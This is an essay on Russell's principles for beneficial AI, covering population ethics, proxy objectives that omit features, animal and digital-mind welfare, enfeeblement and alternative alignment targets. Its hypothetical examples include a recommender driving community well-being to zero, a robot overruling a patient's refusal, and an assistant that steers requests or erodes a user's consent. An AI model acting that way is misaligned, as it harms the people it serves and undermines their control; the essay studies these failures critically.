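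Harsanyi's theorem about adding up utilities gives no guidance when a decision affects who will exist, because it assumes a fixed list of people, each with a utility for every outcome. Someone who exists in only one of two outcomes has no obvious utility in the other. Maximizing total welfare is equivalent to maximizing average welfare when the population is fixed, since the average is the total divided by a constant, but the two rules can rank outcomes in opposite orders when the number of people can change.

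Suppose a machine can create either a world of 10 billion people, each with a welfare of 80, or a world of 10 trillion people, each with a welfare of 1. On this scale, a life below 0 is not worth living.

| | People | Welfare of each | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small world | 10 billion | 80 | 800 billion | 80 |
| Large world | 10 trillion | 1 | 10 trillion | 1 |

The large world has more than twelve times the total well-being of the small one, but the small world has eighty times the average. Ranking worlds by total well-being leads to what Parfit called the *repugnant conclusion*, that for any population of very happy people, there is a better one made up of a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living.

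The total is also extremely sensitive to where zero is set. If everyone's welfare is 2 units lower than the machine estimates, the small world still has a total of 780 billion, but the large world has a total of minus 10 trillion. Watching people's choices can't reveal this error, because shifting all of Harriet's utilities by 2 changes none of her choices. The error is harmless when the population is fixed, but it can make the worst option look best when the population can grow a thousandfold. Robbie might learn something from how people judge their own lives, but a person can want to go on living without thinking it would be good to create another life like theirs.

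Some developers may find the total view attractive. *Suicidal Compassion*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in September 2026, argued that a large fraction of people involved in AI development lean toward maximizing total well-being, and that this endangers humanity. It is an opinion piece, but developers' views could matter a great deal if the principles leave them to choose the rule.

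The choice of rule also affects how hard a machine should work to prevent human extinction. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen notes that even someone confident that human survival is good needs to know *how* good before weighing it against other priorities. If only living people's preferences count, extinction is as bad as the living think it is. On the total view, it could also mean the loss of trillions of worthwhile future lives.

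### Why every ranking has a repugnant consequence

The repugnant conclusion also follows from assumptions that seem much harder to deny than the total view. Suppose the welfare of everyone in the small world rises from 80 to 81, and 9.99 trillion people are added elsewhere, each with a welfare of 0.5. This mixed world seems better than the small one, since everyone already there gains and the newcomers have lives worth living.

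Giving all 10 trillion people in the mixed world a welfare of 1 produces the large world. The total rises from about 5.8 trillion to 10 trillion, the average from about 0.58 to 1, and the inequality disappears. This also seems to be an improvement, although the original 10 billion people lose almost all their welfare. If the mixed world is better than the small one, and the large world is better than the mixed one, the large world must be better than the small one.

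The average view avoids this by denying that the mixed world is an improvement, but it can favor adding people in constant torment over adding people with good lives. Suppose the small world must grow in one of two ways. Adding 10 billion people with good lives, at 60, lowers the average to 70, while adding 500 million people in constant torment, at −100, lowers it only to about 71.4.

Another approach subtracts a critical level, such as 5, from each person's welfare before adding up the total. The small world is then worth 10 billion × 75 = 750 billion, and the large world is worth 10 trillion × (−4) = −40 trillion. But adding a hundred people with a welfare of 1 counts as −400, while adding one person at −100 counts as −105, so creating the tormented person is also the better choice under this rule.

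The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that such trouble is unavoidable. In a theorem published in 2000, he listed three conclusions that a ranking of populations should avoid:

- the repugnant conclusion;
- the *sadistic conclusion*, that it can be better to add people whose lives are not worth living than people whose lives are;
- the *anti-egalitarian conclusion*, that an unequal population can be better than an equal one of the same size with higher total and average welfare.

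Arrhenius added three modest conditions. If two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than everyone in the other, the first is better. If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than those already there, adding more people who are even worse off is at least as bad. And giving enough people excellent lives instead of barely good ones can make up for one person having a life with slightly negative welfare. Arrhenius proved that no ranking meets all six conditions, and he later reached similar results from weaker ones.

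### Thanos and the missing axioms

Russell introduces the subject in *Human Compatible* with Thanos, the villain of the film *Avengers: Infinity War*. Thanos believes that if there were half as many people, those who remained would be more than twice as happy, so he sets out to eliminate the other half. Russell calls this the kind of naïve calculation that gives utilitarianism a bad name.

Thanos's plan to halve the population would increase total welfare if it more than doubled the average welfare of the survivors. For example, 8 billion people with a welfare of 10 each have a total of 80 billion, while 4 billion with a welfare of 21 each have a total of 84 billion. But Thanos has no good evidence that halving the population would have this effect, and the survivors would be grieving for the dead. His plan also involves killing people, which raises objections that a policy of having fewer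 children does not.

Russell notes that Henry Sidgwick reached an apparently similar conclusion in 1874, that the population should be whatever size produces the greatest total happiness. Russell presents Parfit's argument as a slippery slope. For any number of very happy people, utilitarian principles favor twice as many people who are slightly less happy, and repeating this step leads to a vast population with lives barely worth living.

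Russell thinks the question of population size is urgent because capable machines may consider plans that change it, as the Chinese government did with its one-child policy. People will probably ask machines for help with climate change, and some solutions could involve limiting or reducing the population. But if larger populations are better, humanity should work much harder on leaving Earth. Russell warns that we may regret our lack of progress on the question if a machine's calculations lead to the repugnant conclusion or to its opposite, a tiny population of extremely happy people.

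Russell suspects that "we are missing some fundamental axioms", like those that define rational preferences for one person. This seems too hopeful, because Arrhenius's six conditions already contradict each other, and adding a seventh can't make them consistent. A new axiom would help only if it gave people a convincing reason to abandon one of the six.

### The case against a single utility function

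The computer scientist Peter Eckersley (2018), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, draws a different lesson from Arrhenius. If every complete ranking of populations violates strong moral intuitions, he argues, then a machine that makes high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't use one. A utility function always provides a complete ranking, because it assigns each outcome a number and any two numbers can be compared. A machine with a utility function will therefore act with complete confidence on a verdict that most people would reject.

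Eckersley's alternative is to build uncertainty into the objective. He proves that an impossibility result also sets a minimum for how uncertain the machine should be. In the example, three judgments seem right:

1. The mixed world is better than the small one.
2. The large world is better than the mixed one.
3. The small world is better than the large one.

Any consistent ranking of the three worlds contradicts at least one of these judgments. If Robbie divides its probability among rankings, the three judgments' probabilities of being wrong add up to at least 1, so at least one judgment has a probability of at least 1/3 of being wrong. With a circle of *n* judgments, the 1/3 becomes 1/*n*. Robbie could then act by itself only on comparisons it was nearly sure of and refer the rest to people.

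The machine could also leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, as with the incomplete preferences that Benavoli and colleagues recommend for Harriet's two jobs. Accepting any two of the three judgments forces Robbie to reject the third, so it must leave at least two of the pairs unranked to avoid contradicting any of the judgments.

The uncertainty in Russell's second principle doesn't have the same effect. Robbie is unsure which utility function is right, but it acts on the average of its hypotheses, and that average ranks every outcome. More evidence about people may only confirm that they hold all three judgments, which no utility function can satisfy together. Eckersley's argument therefore applies to Robbie despite its initial uncertainty.

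His proposal has a drawback too. A machine with gaps in its ranking still has to act, and a series of permissible steps could lead to a bad outcome. Suppose Robbie can't rank the small world against the large one, or the large world against a slightly poorer version of the small one. It might move from the small world to the large one and then to the poorer small one, which it ranks below the world it started with. Robbie could avoid this by keeping a record of the options it has passed up and never choosing anything worse than one of them. But this rule only stops the second step, and by then the 10 trillion people already exist.

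### Acting before anyone has an answer

One response is to divide belief among moral theories as Robbie divides it among hypotheses about Harriet. Russell doubts that it makes sense to give a moral theory a probability, and asks what the probability is that Thanos is exactly right. Even if it does make sense, competing theories can recommend very different actions, so he thinks people need to resolve the uncertainty before they make momentous decisions or entrust them to machines.

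The numbers support his worry. The large world beats the small one by 9.2 trillion on the total view and loses by 79 on the average view. If a machine multiplied each difference by the probability it gave that view, it would choose the large world even if it gave the total view a probability of one in 100 billion. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord, whose 2017 paper on the subject Russell cites, found that as more lives are at stake, this method increasingly favors the total view and critical-level views, even for someone who thinks they are probably wrong.

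Designers could stop this by scoring each theory's best option 1 and its worst 0. The machine would then follow the more probable of the two theories. But as with Harriet and Omar, the result could depend on which other options were listed. Moral uncertainty therefore gives a machine a way to act, but how many people there will be then depends on the choice of scale.

Russell's own answer is to settle the matter first and leave such decisions to people until then. This is safer when a machine proposes something like settling another planet, but it is much harder to apply to ordinary policy. A machine that plans a city's housing will affect how many children people have, whether it recommends family homes, small apartments or no building at all. If a machine had to ask permission for anything that might change *who* is born, it would have to ask even about routine decisions such as bus timetables.

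People could instead require approval only for plans that change the expected number of births by more than, say, 1 percent. But 70 plans that each raise it by 1 percent would together double it, so the limit would have to apply to all the machine's plans combined. The people giving approval would also all be alive now. They may well vote for the power stations, so later generations would again depend on how much the living care about them.

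A machine could also try to keep options open, as Russell expects a robot to do when it knows nothing about people's preferences. Keeping options open for later generations is a strong reason to prevent extinction, preserve the forest and avoid leaks that nobody can clean up. It also favors caution about population growth, since a population of 10 billion can grow later, while one of 10 trillion can shrink only if people die or have far fewer children.

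But keeping an option open means not using it. If each generation must save a fuel reserve for the next, nobody ever burns it, and the poor of every generation do without. Waiting isn't neutral between the theories either, because on the total view, every generation that stays at 10 billion people instead of 10 trillion forgoes 9.2 trillion units of welfare. The machine would also have to decide whose options matter more when a living couple's freedom to have a large family leaves less land for people born later.

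Representatives could at least speak for future people. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who advises public bodies and reviews their decisions but can't veto them. Robbie could treat such a representative as one more person it serves, and so have some behavior to learn from. The representative could object to the power stations without knowing who will be alive in 200 years, because nearly anyone would rather not live with a leak.

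This is the most promising reply for choices that affect how well future people live, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give the representative. A single vote among 8 billion would change nothing, but if the representative had a vote for each of 100 billion future people, it would outvote everyone alive. Living people also appoint the representative and can abolish the post, as Israel's parliament in effect did with a similar office after 2006.

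A representative of future people has no obvious instructions about how many people there should be. Different people would exist in a large world than in a small one, and each group might prefer its own world, so there is no neutral list of clients until someone has chosen between the worlds. A legislature could limit how far machines may change the size of the population, and revise the limits as people learn more. The limits would be somewhat arbitrary, but people could see them and argue about them more easily than a population target hidden in a machine's utility function.

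## Values and beings that human preferences may not cover

People born in 200 years will at least have preferences of their own, but a hen's suffering may matter even if no human ever thinks about it. Other things matter a great deal to people but may never enter a machine's estimate of what they want. In both cases, the omission objection would apply again, because a powerful optimizer will sacrifice anything valuable that its objective leaves out.

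Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports that Russell himself makes this objection to reward functions. His first principle avoids it in theory, but in practice Robbie the robot acts on its estimate of the preferences of Harriet, the human, which can be incomplete.

### When an objective leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when such a gap does serious damage. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each. The features draw on the same limited resources, so eventually more of one means less of another. The person gives a robot a *proxy*, an objective that covers only some of the features.

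Their example is a site that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and the site's true value is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Community well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Suppose the site starts with little revenue and a contented community, and that no feature can fall below zero:

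| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Early on, improving the proxy also improves the site. In the last step, the system gives up all the remaining diversity and well-being to raise the proxy by 0.14.

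Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible value. They also identify when this is disastrous, meaning that the person's well-being falls below any given level. Roughly, this happens when a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted feature can fall far enough.

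The omitted features decline because they use resources that the listed ones could use. Robbie has a reason to throw out Harriet's old letters if it can fill the drawer with something on its list, but not if the drawer would stay empty. NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, reported that reviewers were concerned about how far the results apply to current real-world settings. Many real systems also stop optimizing well before the last row of the table, so the result matters most for machines that can keep going for a long time.

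Robbie might seem safe because it is uncertain what Harriet wants. But an assistance game starts with a set of hypotheses, Θ, that somebody had to write down. Suppose every hypothesis in Θ gives some weight to revenue and the rest to engagement. Robbie thinks that revenue's weight is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. Its expected reward is then

0.5 × revenue + 0.5 × engagement,

which is the proxy from the table divided by two, so Robbie will also drive well-being to zero. Allowing every weight between 0 and 1 would make Θ infinite, but it would still cover only two features. If Harriet complained about the unhappy community, Robbie could interpret her complaint only as evidence about how much she likes revenue. This is the misspecified prior that can also make a machine stop deferring.

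Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. The first forbids the robot to affect anything its objective doesn't include, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the table, though, this would leave the site where it started, because with diversity and well-being fixed at 7, revenue and engagement can't add up to more than 2. The robot would also have to recognize its effects on features nobody had told it about.

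The other remedy is for the person to keep revising the proxy. This works if the robot wastes nothing, so that it reduces an omitted feature only to free resources for a listed one. The person lists the features that would currently add the most value for the resources they use, lets the robot run briefly, and then reassesses the list. At the start, those features are revenue and engagement. When all four features reach 5, none is a better use of resources than the others, and the person stops the robot with the value at 20, the highest possible.

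Combining the remedies also reaches 20. Each time, the person lists one scarce feature and one plentiful one and holds the rest fixed. Trading diversity for revenue brings both to 5, and then trading well-being for engagement brings those two to 5 as well. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated trades of this kind lead to the best outcome in their model.

These results support Russell's view that machines must keep getting information from people. But this works only if the person sees all the features, judges their importance and can stop the robot, and if the robot doesn't change the world faster than she can react. Someone also has to notice when well-being is falling.

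People face a similar problem with contracts, which can't cover every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, compares designing a reward function to drafting a contract. A mover whose contract mentions only boxes still won't trample the flower beds, because custom and law cover what the contract leaves out. A robot would need some access to the same customs.

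An estimate can also go wrong by including too much. Suppose Harriet saves for trips that are each worth 100 to her, and she can afford one every 50 months. Robbie sees how carefully she saves and wrongly values a full bank account at 3 a month. By Robbie's estimate, taking the trips is worth just over 2 a month and never spending the money is worth 3, so Robbie keeps her at home. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a similar example to show that even a small reward for a means can produce severe misalignment. People spend much of their lives pursuing means, so a machine that learns from behavior could easily make this mistake.

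### Animals

The machine's objective counts animals only as far as people care about them, so better estimates of human preferences would not bring in animals' own interests. Russell thinks this might still protect animals fairly well, because many people do care about them and a machine would act on that concern less shortsightedly than people do.

Suppose the robot Robbie is planning egg production for a town of 1,000 people. Cages would benefit each person by 2 units, but each person's distress at the hens' suffering would subtract 0.5. Robbie counts only human preferences, so the total is 1,000 × 1.5 = +1,500 and it builds the cages. If 100,000 hens each lose 1 unit, counting a hen's unit at even 2 percent of a person's would change the total to 1,500 − 2,000 = −500.

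People raise and kill more than 70 billion mammals and birds a year, most of them in conditions that many of the same people say they dislike. A machine that learned mainly from purchases would infer that the dislike is weak. If it gave more weight to what people say, its designers would be making a normative assumption about which behavior reflects people's real concern.

*AI Alignment: The Case for Including Animals* (Tse, Moret and colleagues, 2025) objects that alignment proposals largely disregard most of the world's *moral patients*, beings whose interests count morally for their own sake. One co-author, the philosopher Peter Singer, has argued since the 1970s that similar interests deserve equal consideration whatever the species. The paper argues for much less. It starts from the premise that we should prevent harm to animals when doing so involves no significant costs, and concludes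 that AI systems should have at least a basic level of concern for animal welfare. In a 2026 reply to two critics, listed on PhilPeople, Tse, Moret and colleagues explain that they said "basic" for practical reasons, not because they think concern should stop there.

*AI Ethics Guidelines* argues that guidelines for AI should explicitly mention sentient animals, mainly because animals remain morally and socially invisible despite growing public concern for them. If that is right, Russell can't assume that a machine will automatically reflect people's concern for animals.

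Russell has a good reason not to add every sentient creature to the sum. By a common estimate, there are about 10 quintillion insects, more than a billion for every person. If insects can suffer, and each counted for a billionth of a person, together they would outweigh humanity, and a powerful machine might reasonably decide against the people who built it. This is an argument against maximizing the welfare of all creatures, but not against the modest proposal, a rule against harming animals when people can easily avoid it. That rule would rule out the cages if a decent barn were only slightly more expensive, without letting the interests of insects override those of people.

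The third principle's method of learning preferences from behavior would work for animals too. Welfare scientists have let hens choose between a cage and an outdoor run, and between different kinds of floor. Robbie could learn from those choices. But a hen can't judge a plan for a barn or press an off switch to stop it, so she would depend more than Harriet does on Robbie estimating preferences correctly.

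### Digital minds

Machines might become moral patients. Russell wrote in 2019 that nobody in AI would know where to start on making a machine conscious. By 2025, companies were treating the question as practical. That August, Anthropic let some of its models end persistently abusive conversations, partly as a precaution in case models have welfare. The same month, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued that companies should not build AI that *seems* conscious, because people will start demanding rights for it.

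Some philosophers think there is a non-negligible chance that near-future AI systems will have welfare, and worry that safety measures could harm them. The combined evidence from leading theories of consciousness counts against 2024 language models being conscious, though not decisively.

Russell's first principle would give a machine's suffering no weight unless people cared about it. A purely altruistic Robbie would never ask for better treatment for its own sake, so its silence would give Harriet no evidence about whether it was suffering. Its complaints would be only weak evidence, because training shapes a model's statements about itself.

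Adding digital minds to the sum would be dangerous, however, because a company could run 10 billion copies of one program and outnumber humanity. The copies could dominate the total more easily than a utility monster could. The danger of giving machines equal weight is a reason to avoid building machines that might suffer, at least until people understand the question better, but it is not evidence that machines can't suffer. Designers would have to adopt this rule themselves, since Robbie could not infer it from what Harriet buys.

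### Knowledge, autonomy and rights

Hens, and possibly machines, have interests of their own. Some philosophers go further and hold that knowledge, friendship or achievement makes a life better whether or not the person wants it. Derek Parfit called these views *objective-list theories*, in contrast to theories on which a good life consists of getting what one wants.

John Rawls imagined a talented man who wants only to count blades of grass. A machine that followed his preferences would help him count, while one that followed an objective list of what makes a life good might steer him toward mathematics or friends. He might resent that for the rest of his life. Most people feel that the first machine misses something, but few would want the second to run their lives.

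Preferences in Russell's sense already include much of what is on such lists. Nozick asked whether people would plug into an *experience machine* that gave them any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many say no, because they want to write a good novel, not just feel as if they had. Harriet's preferences are about what actually happens, so Robbie wouldn't put her in the tank to make her feel successful.

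The two views give different answers when no human wants to protect something valuable. In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last person on Earth destroying every plant and animal before he dies. If he prefers to do this, a machine that serves living humans will help him. Even if only plants and rocks were at stake, many people would still think he was doing something wrong.

Russell can reply that anyone who makes this objection prefers a world in which the forest survives, and that the machine serves this preference, among others, while such people are alive. It is hard to see why designers should build in a value that no human would endorse even after careful thought, or how they would discover it. Given this reply, leaving out impersonal goods is much less worrying in practice than leaving out hens, because a hen has a stake in her own life whether or not anyone defends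 her interests.

Autonomy raises a different problem, because people do care about it but may not want a machine to weigh it against other things they care about. Suppose Harriet refuses a medical treatment because she is afraid. Robbie estimates that the treatment would raise her utility by 20 and that being overruled would lower it by 8, so it would treat her against her will. Critics in the tradition of Immanuel Kant would say that Robbie must respect her refusal whatever the benefit, and that it misunderstands the refusal by assigning it a number. Raising the 8 to 25 would make Robbie respect her refusal, but for a reason these critics reject, and a treatment that raised her utility by more than 25 would reverse the decision. The right to life raises the same problem, because Russell treats it as a fixed limit although his principles support only a very large weight.

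### Enfeeblement

People can also lose their autonomy without anyone overruling them. Russell worries that people who leave everything to capable machines will become enfeebled, no longer able to run their own civilization. In *Human Compatible*, he estimates that around 100 billion people have spent a trillion person-years learning what earlier generations knew and passing it on. Machines could remove the practical reason to keep doing this.

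In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, Russell says the first principle covers the concern that machines could enfeeble people, because people don't want that in the long run. A machine that understood their preferences would sometimes refuse to help, as a parent does when a child should learn to tie her own shoes.

The book also describes a conflict between what each person wants and what is good for everyone. Suppose a town has 1,000 people and learning to run the water supply takes 5 units of effort. The learner gets 2 units of satisfaction, and every townsperson, including the learner, gains 0.01 from having one more person who could take over if the machines failed. Learning brings the individual 2 + 0.01 − 5 = −2.99, so nobody learns. If everyone learned, each would get 2 + 10 − 5 = 7. A Robbie that added up everyone's utilities would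 therefore encourage people to learn, even though each would rather it did the work.

The principles give a machine a reason to prevent enfeeblement, but they leave two problems. First, a company whose robot tells people to do things themselves will lose customers to one whose robot doesn't. Second, people may lose the wish for independence along with their skills. People who have never run anything may get no satisfaction from doing so and may not see the danger in depending on machines. The notes to the 80,000 Hours interview include the question of whether people could end up like lazy children, too undeveloped to know what they really want. Human behavior would then be a poor guide to human interests, and the third principle gives Robbie no other source of information about them. Robbie would have to act on the wish for independence while people still had it.

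### Humans who serve ants

Even healthy, educated people may want too little, because they can't imagine what is possible. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* explores this through the imaginary memoirs of humans who work for ants. The humans stand for a superintelligent AI, and the ants for us.

In the first memoir, humans spear anteaters and build bridges for the ants. They do these tasks well but never study anything else, so when a disease strikes the colonies, they don't know what to do. In another, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten a colony. They cover much of the land with anteater farms so that they can drop anteaters beside colonies and then kill the anteaters. The ants could not have predicted this and can't even understand it afterward.

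Restricting the humans makes them safer but less useful. Some are allowed to take only actions that ants can recognize, so they can lead an infected ant away from the colony but can't develop an antifungal drug, and the colonies collapse. Others are allowed to do anything except alter the sacred Ant Hill. They fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect the ants, who never leave Earth or learn that other planets exist.

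Conitzer connects the last memoir with learning uncertain preferences from behavior. In it, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, the council has decided that they would like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster.

Serving present preferences may limit later growth, but it needn't limit the means of satisfying those preferences. An ant that wants its colony to survive has a reason to want the antifungal, though it could never ask for one. Robbie could likewise cure a disease by methods that Harriet would never understand. The harder cases involve new ends. An ant that could understand space travel would be so different from a real ant that there may be no fact about what the real one would choose. In that case,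 no θ would be the true one, however many hypotheses were considered, and more evidence wouldn't help. Conitzer suggests that the Council might fall back on maximizing the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but this would be the humans' idea of what is good for ants.

Unlike ants, people can ask for help in understanding. Harriet could want Robbie to explain new possibilities, teach her children, and leave large choices open until somebody is able to judge them. Setting aside physical enhancement of the brain, Conitzer doubts that humans will be able to understand everything important. Even so, letting people grow in understanding before they choose seems better than having a council guess. But this plan would give Robbie influence over what people become, so it would still need rules about how Robbie may change them.

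Conitzer thinks a lot depends on *moral realism*, the view that there are facts about right and wrong independent of what anyone wants. If it is true, a superintelligent machine might find those facts and fill in what human preferences leave out. But he also asks whether people would accept those facts if the right thing turned out to be letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a society of lizards. If they wouldn't, they have a reason to keep Russell's principle even if it leaves out something that matters morally.

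### Values that no single scale can measure

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue that preferences are the wrong foundation even for what people do care about. They call a preference a *thin* concept because it records only that one option ranks above another. People arrive at preferences by applying *thick* concepts such as honesty, beauty or health, which both describe and evaluate.

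Suppose Harriet won't let Robbie lie to a neighbor. She may think lying is wrong, or she may only fear that the neighbor will find out. If the neighbor couldn't find out, she would still forbid the lie in the first case but allow it in the second. These are different preferences in Russell's wide sense, but Robbie sees only the refusal, so it needs to learn her reasons to predict her choices in other situations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modeling a decision in three stages, in which a person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs those standards against one another where possible, and then decides.

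Sometimes the weighing fails. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A person facing this choice may have incomplete preferences, like Harriet's between her two jobs. A Robbie that scored each option would always favor one, and might steer that person toward it before they had decided.

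Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't think a machine is irrational if its ranking has gaps, since it can avoid bad trades by keeping track of the options it has turned down. They add that maximizing expected utility exactly often takes too much computation. Calling a machine a utility maximizer also predicts little, because any behavior, including doing nothing, fits some utility function. These arguments show only that a machine can have gaps and still be rational, but the case of the two countries is a good reason to want such gaps.

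Gaps in a machine's ranking of outcomes can also remove a motive for manipulation. Suppose Robbie scores 9 each time it tidies the kitchen as asked and 4 each time it completes a tax form as asked, and it aims for the highest total over the year. It then gains by getting Harriet to ask for more tidying. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a machine should rank two outcomes against each other only if they follow the same sequence of requests. Robbie would then do each task as well as it could, with no reason to prefer one request to another. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to engineer this at scale.

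### Choosing another target

If machines shouldn't maximize the satisfaction of preferences, designers need something else for them to aim at. The philosopher Iason Gabriel compared six candidates in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). Suppose Harriet is trying to quit smoking and tells Robbie to get her some cigarettes:

| Target | What Robbie might do |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Take the nearest pack, even if it belongs to a neighbor |
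| Expressed intentions | Buy her usual brand |
| Revealed preferences | Keep the house stocked, since she smokes every day |
| Informed preferences | Remind her that she wanted to quit |
| Interests or well-being | Refuse, because smoking is bad for her |
| Values | Do what it morally ought to, by her standards or society's |

Russell's principle falls somewhere between revealed and informed preferences. Gabriel favors aligning AI with moral values instead, because even well-informed preferences can harm others. Since people disagree about morality, he looks for principles they could all accept. These might come from human rights, or from asking what people would choose without knowing their own place in society.

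Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find moral targets of this kind hard to put into practice, which is one reason they prefer standards for particular social roles. They argue that RLHF already works this way to some extent, since raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than whether they personally want it.

Negotiated standards needn't follow the majority. For example, most users might enjoy a chatbot that can write copyrighted stories, but the copyright holders could have a veto. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think standards are more realistic than a machine that maximizes everyone's satisfaction, because planning for everyone at once is too hard to compute and no company or government with a real chance of building one has an incentive to make it impartial.

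Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, warns against any fixed target, whether it consists of preferences, principles or rewards. He combines three older philosophical problems. Facts about what people choose don't determine what they ought to choose. Values such as liberty and equality may have no common measure, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued. A powerful system changes the world so much that the concepts in its instructions no longer apply.

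His example of the last problem is consent. Designers tell an assistant to act only with the user's approval. As it becomes part of her life and wins her trust, she starts to approve things she would once have refused. The assistant still gets her approval, but that approval no longer means what the designers intended.

Spizzirri argues that solving one problem makes another worse. For example, keeping several objectives without fixed weights is consistent with Berlin's point, but the objectives may change meaning as the system operates. He admits that this doesn't prove a fixed specification could never work.

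He says assistance games fall into the trap too, which is only partly fair. Robbie's estimate of θ keeps changing, so its objective isn't fixed the way a handwritten reward is. But Θ is fixed, and so is the assumption that Harriet's values take the form of a utility function. Russell could loosen both by letting Robbie add new features and by giving each person several utilities, as Benavoli and colleagues propose. These changes would be compatible with his second principle but not with the word "maximize" in the first, at least where Harriet's own values don't rank the options.

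Spizzirri's remedy is a specification that people keep revising as the system operates. But a system that can change what people approve of can also change their revisions. In the consent example, the trusting user might willingly rewrite the rule in the assistant's favor. Some commitments therefore have to be harder to revise than others, and he doesn't settle which ones.

### What agreed norms leave out

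Agreed norms also have gaps, because hens and people who haven't been born can't negotiate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow machines to follow norms that people *would* agree to if they negotiated, which helps when the affected people are only absent. It is much less clear what it would mean for a hen to agree. A human trustee could speak for her, but living people would decide how much say the trustee had, as they would for a representative of future people. The hen's protection would then depend on how much people care about her, as it does under Russell's principles.

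People with little power could also do badly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want standards that nobody could reasonably reject, not just whatever the strongest parties will accept. But real negotiators include companies and governments that can walk away. If no agreement is possible, the researchers suggest that each party could run its own system where this does little harm to others, and that most parties would still accept minimal safety standards to avoid the worst outcomes.

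A list of norms will also always omit something. Suppose the norms forbid dumping waste in rivers but don't mention groundwater. A machine that maximizes profit within those norms will pollute the groundwater, just as the recommender in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example used up the community's well-being. A machine with a limited task, such as emptying one factory's tanks by Friday at a licensed site, has no incentive to exploit the omission. To protect what the norms omit, designers must therefore also limit how hard and how widely the machine optimizes.

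Russell also replies that people need some basis for choosing norms. They will presumably support a norm because they expect to prefer life under it, so preferences still matter when they negotiate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would agree that preferences are useful evidence, but they think people also give one another reasons, and sometimes accept a rule because it is fair to someone else. Russell could count that acceptance as a preference too, since his definition covers everything a person cares about. The remaining dispute is whether a machine should add up everything people care about and maximize the total.
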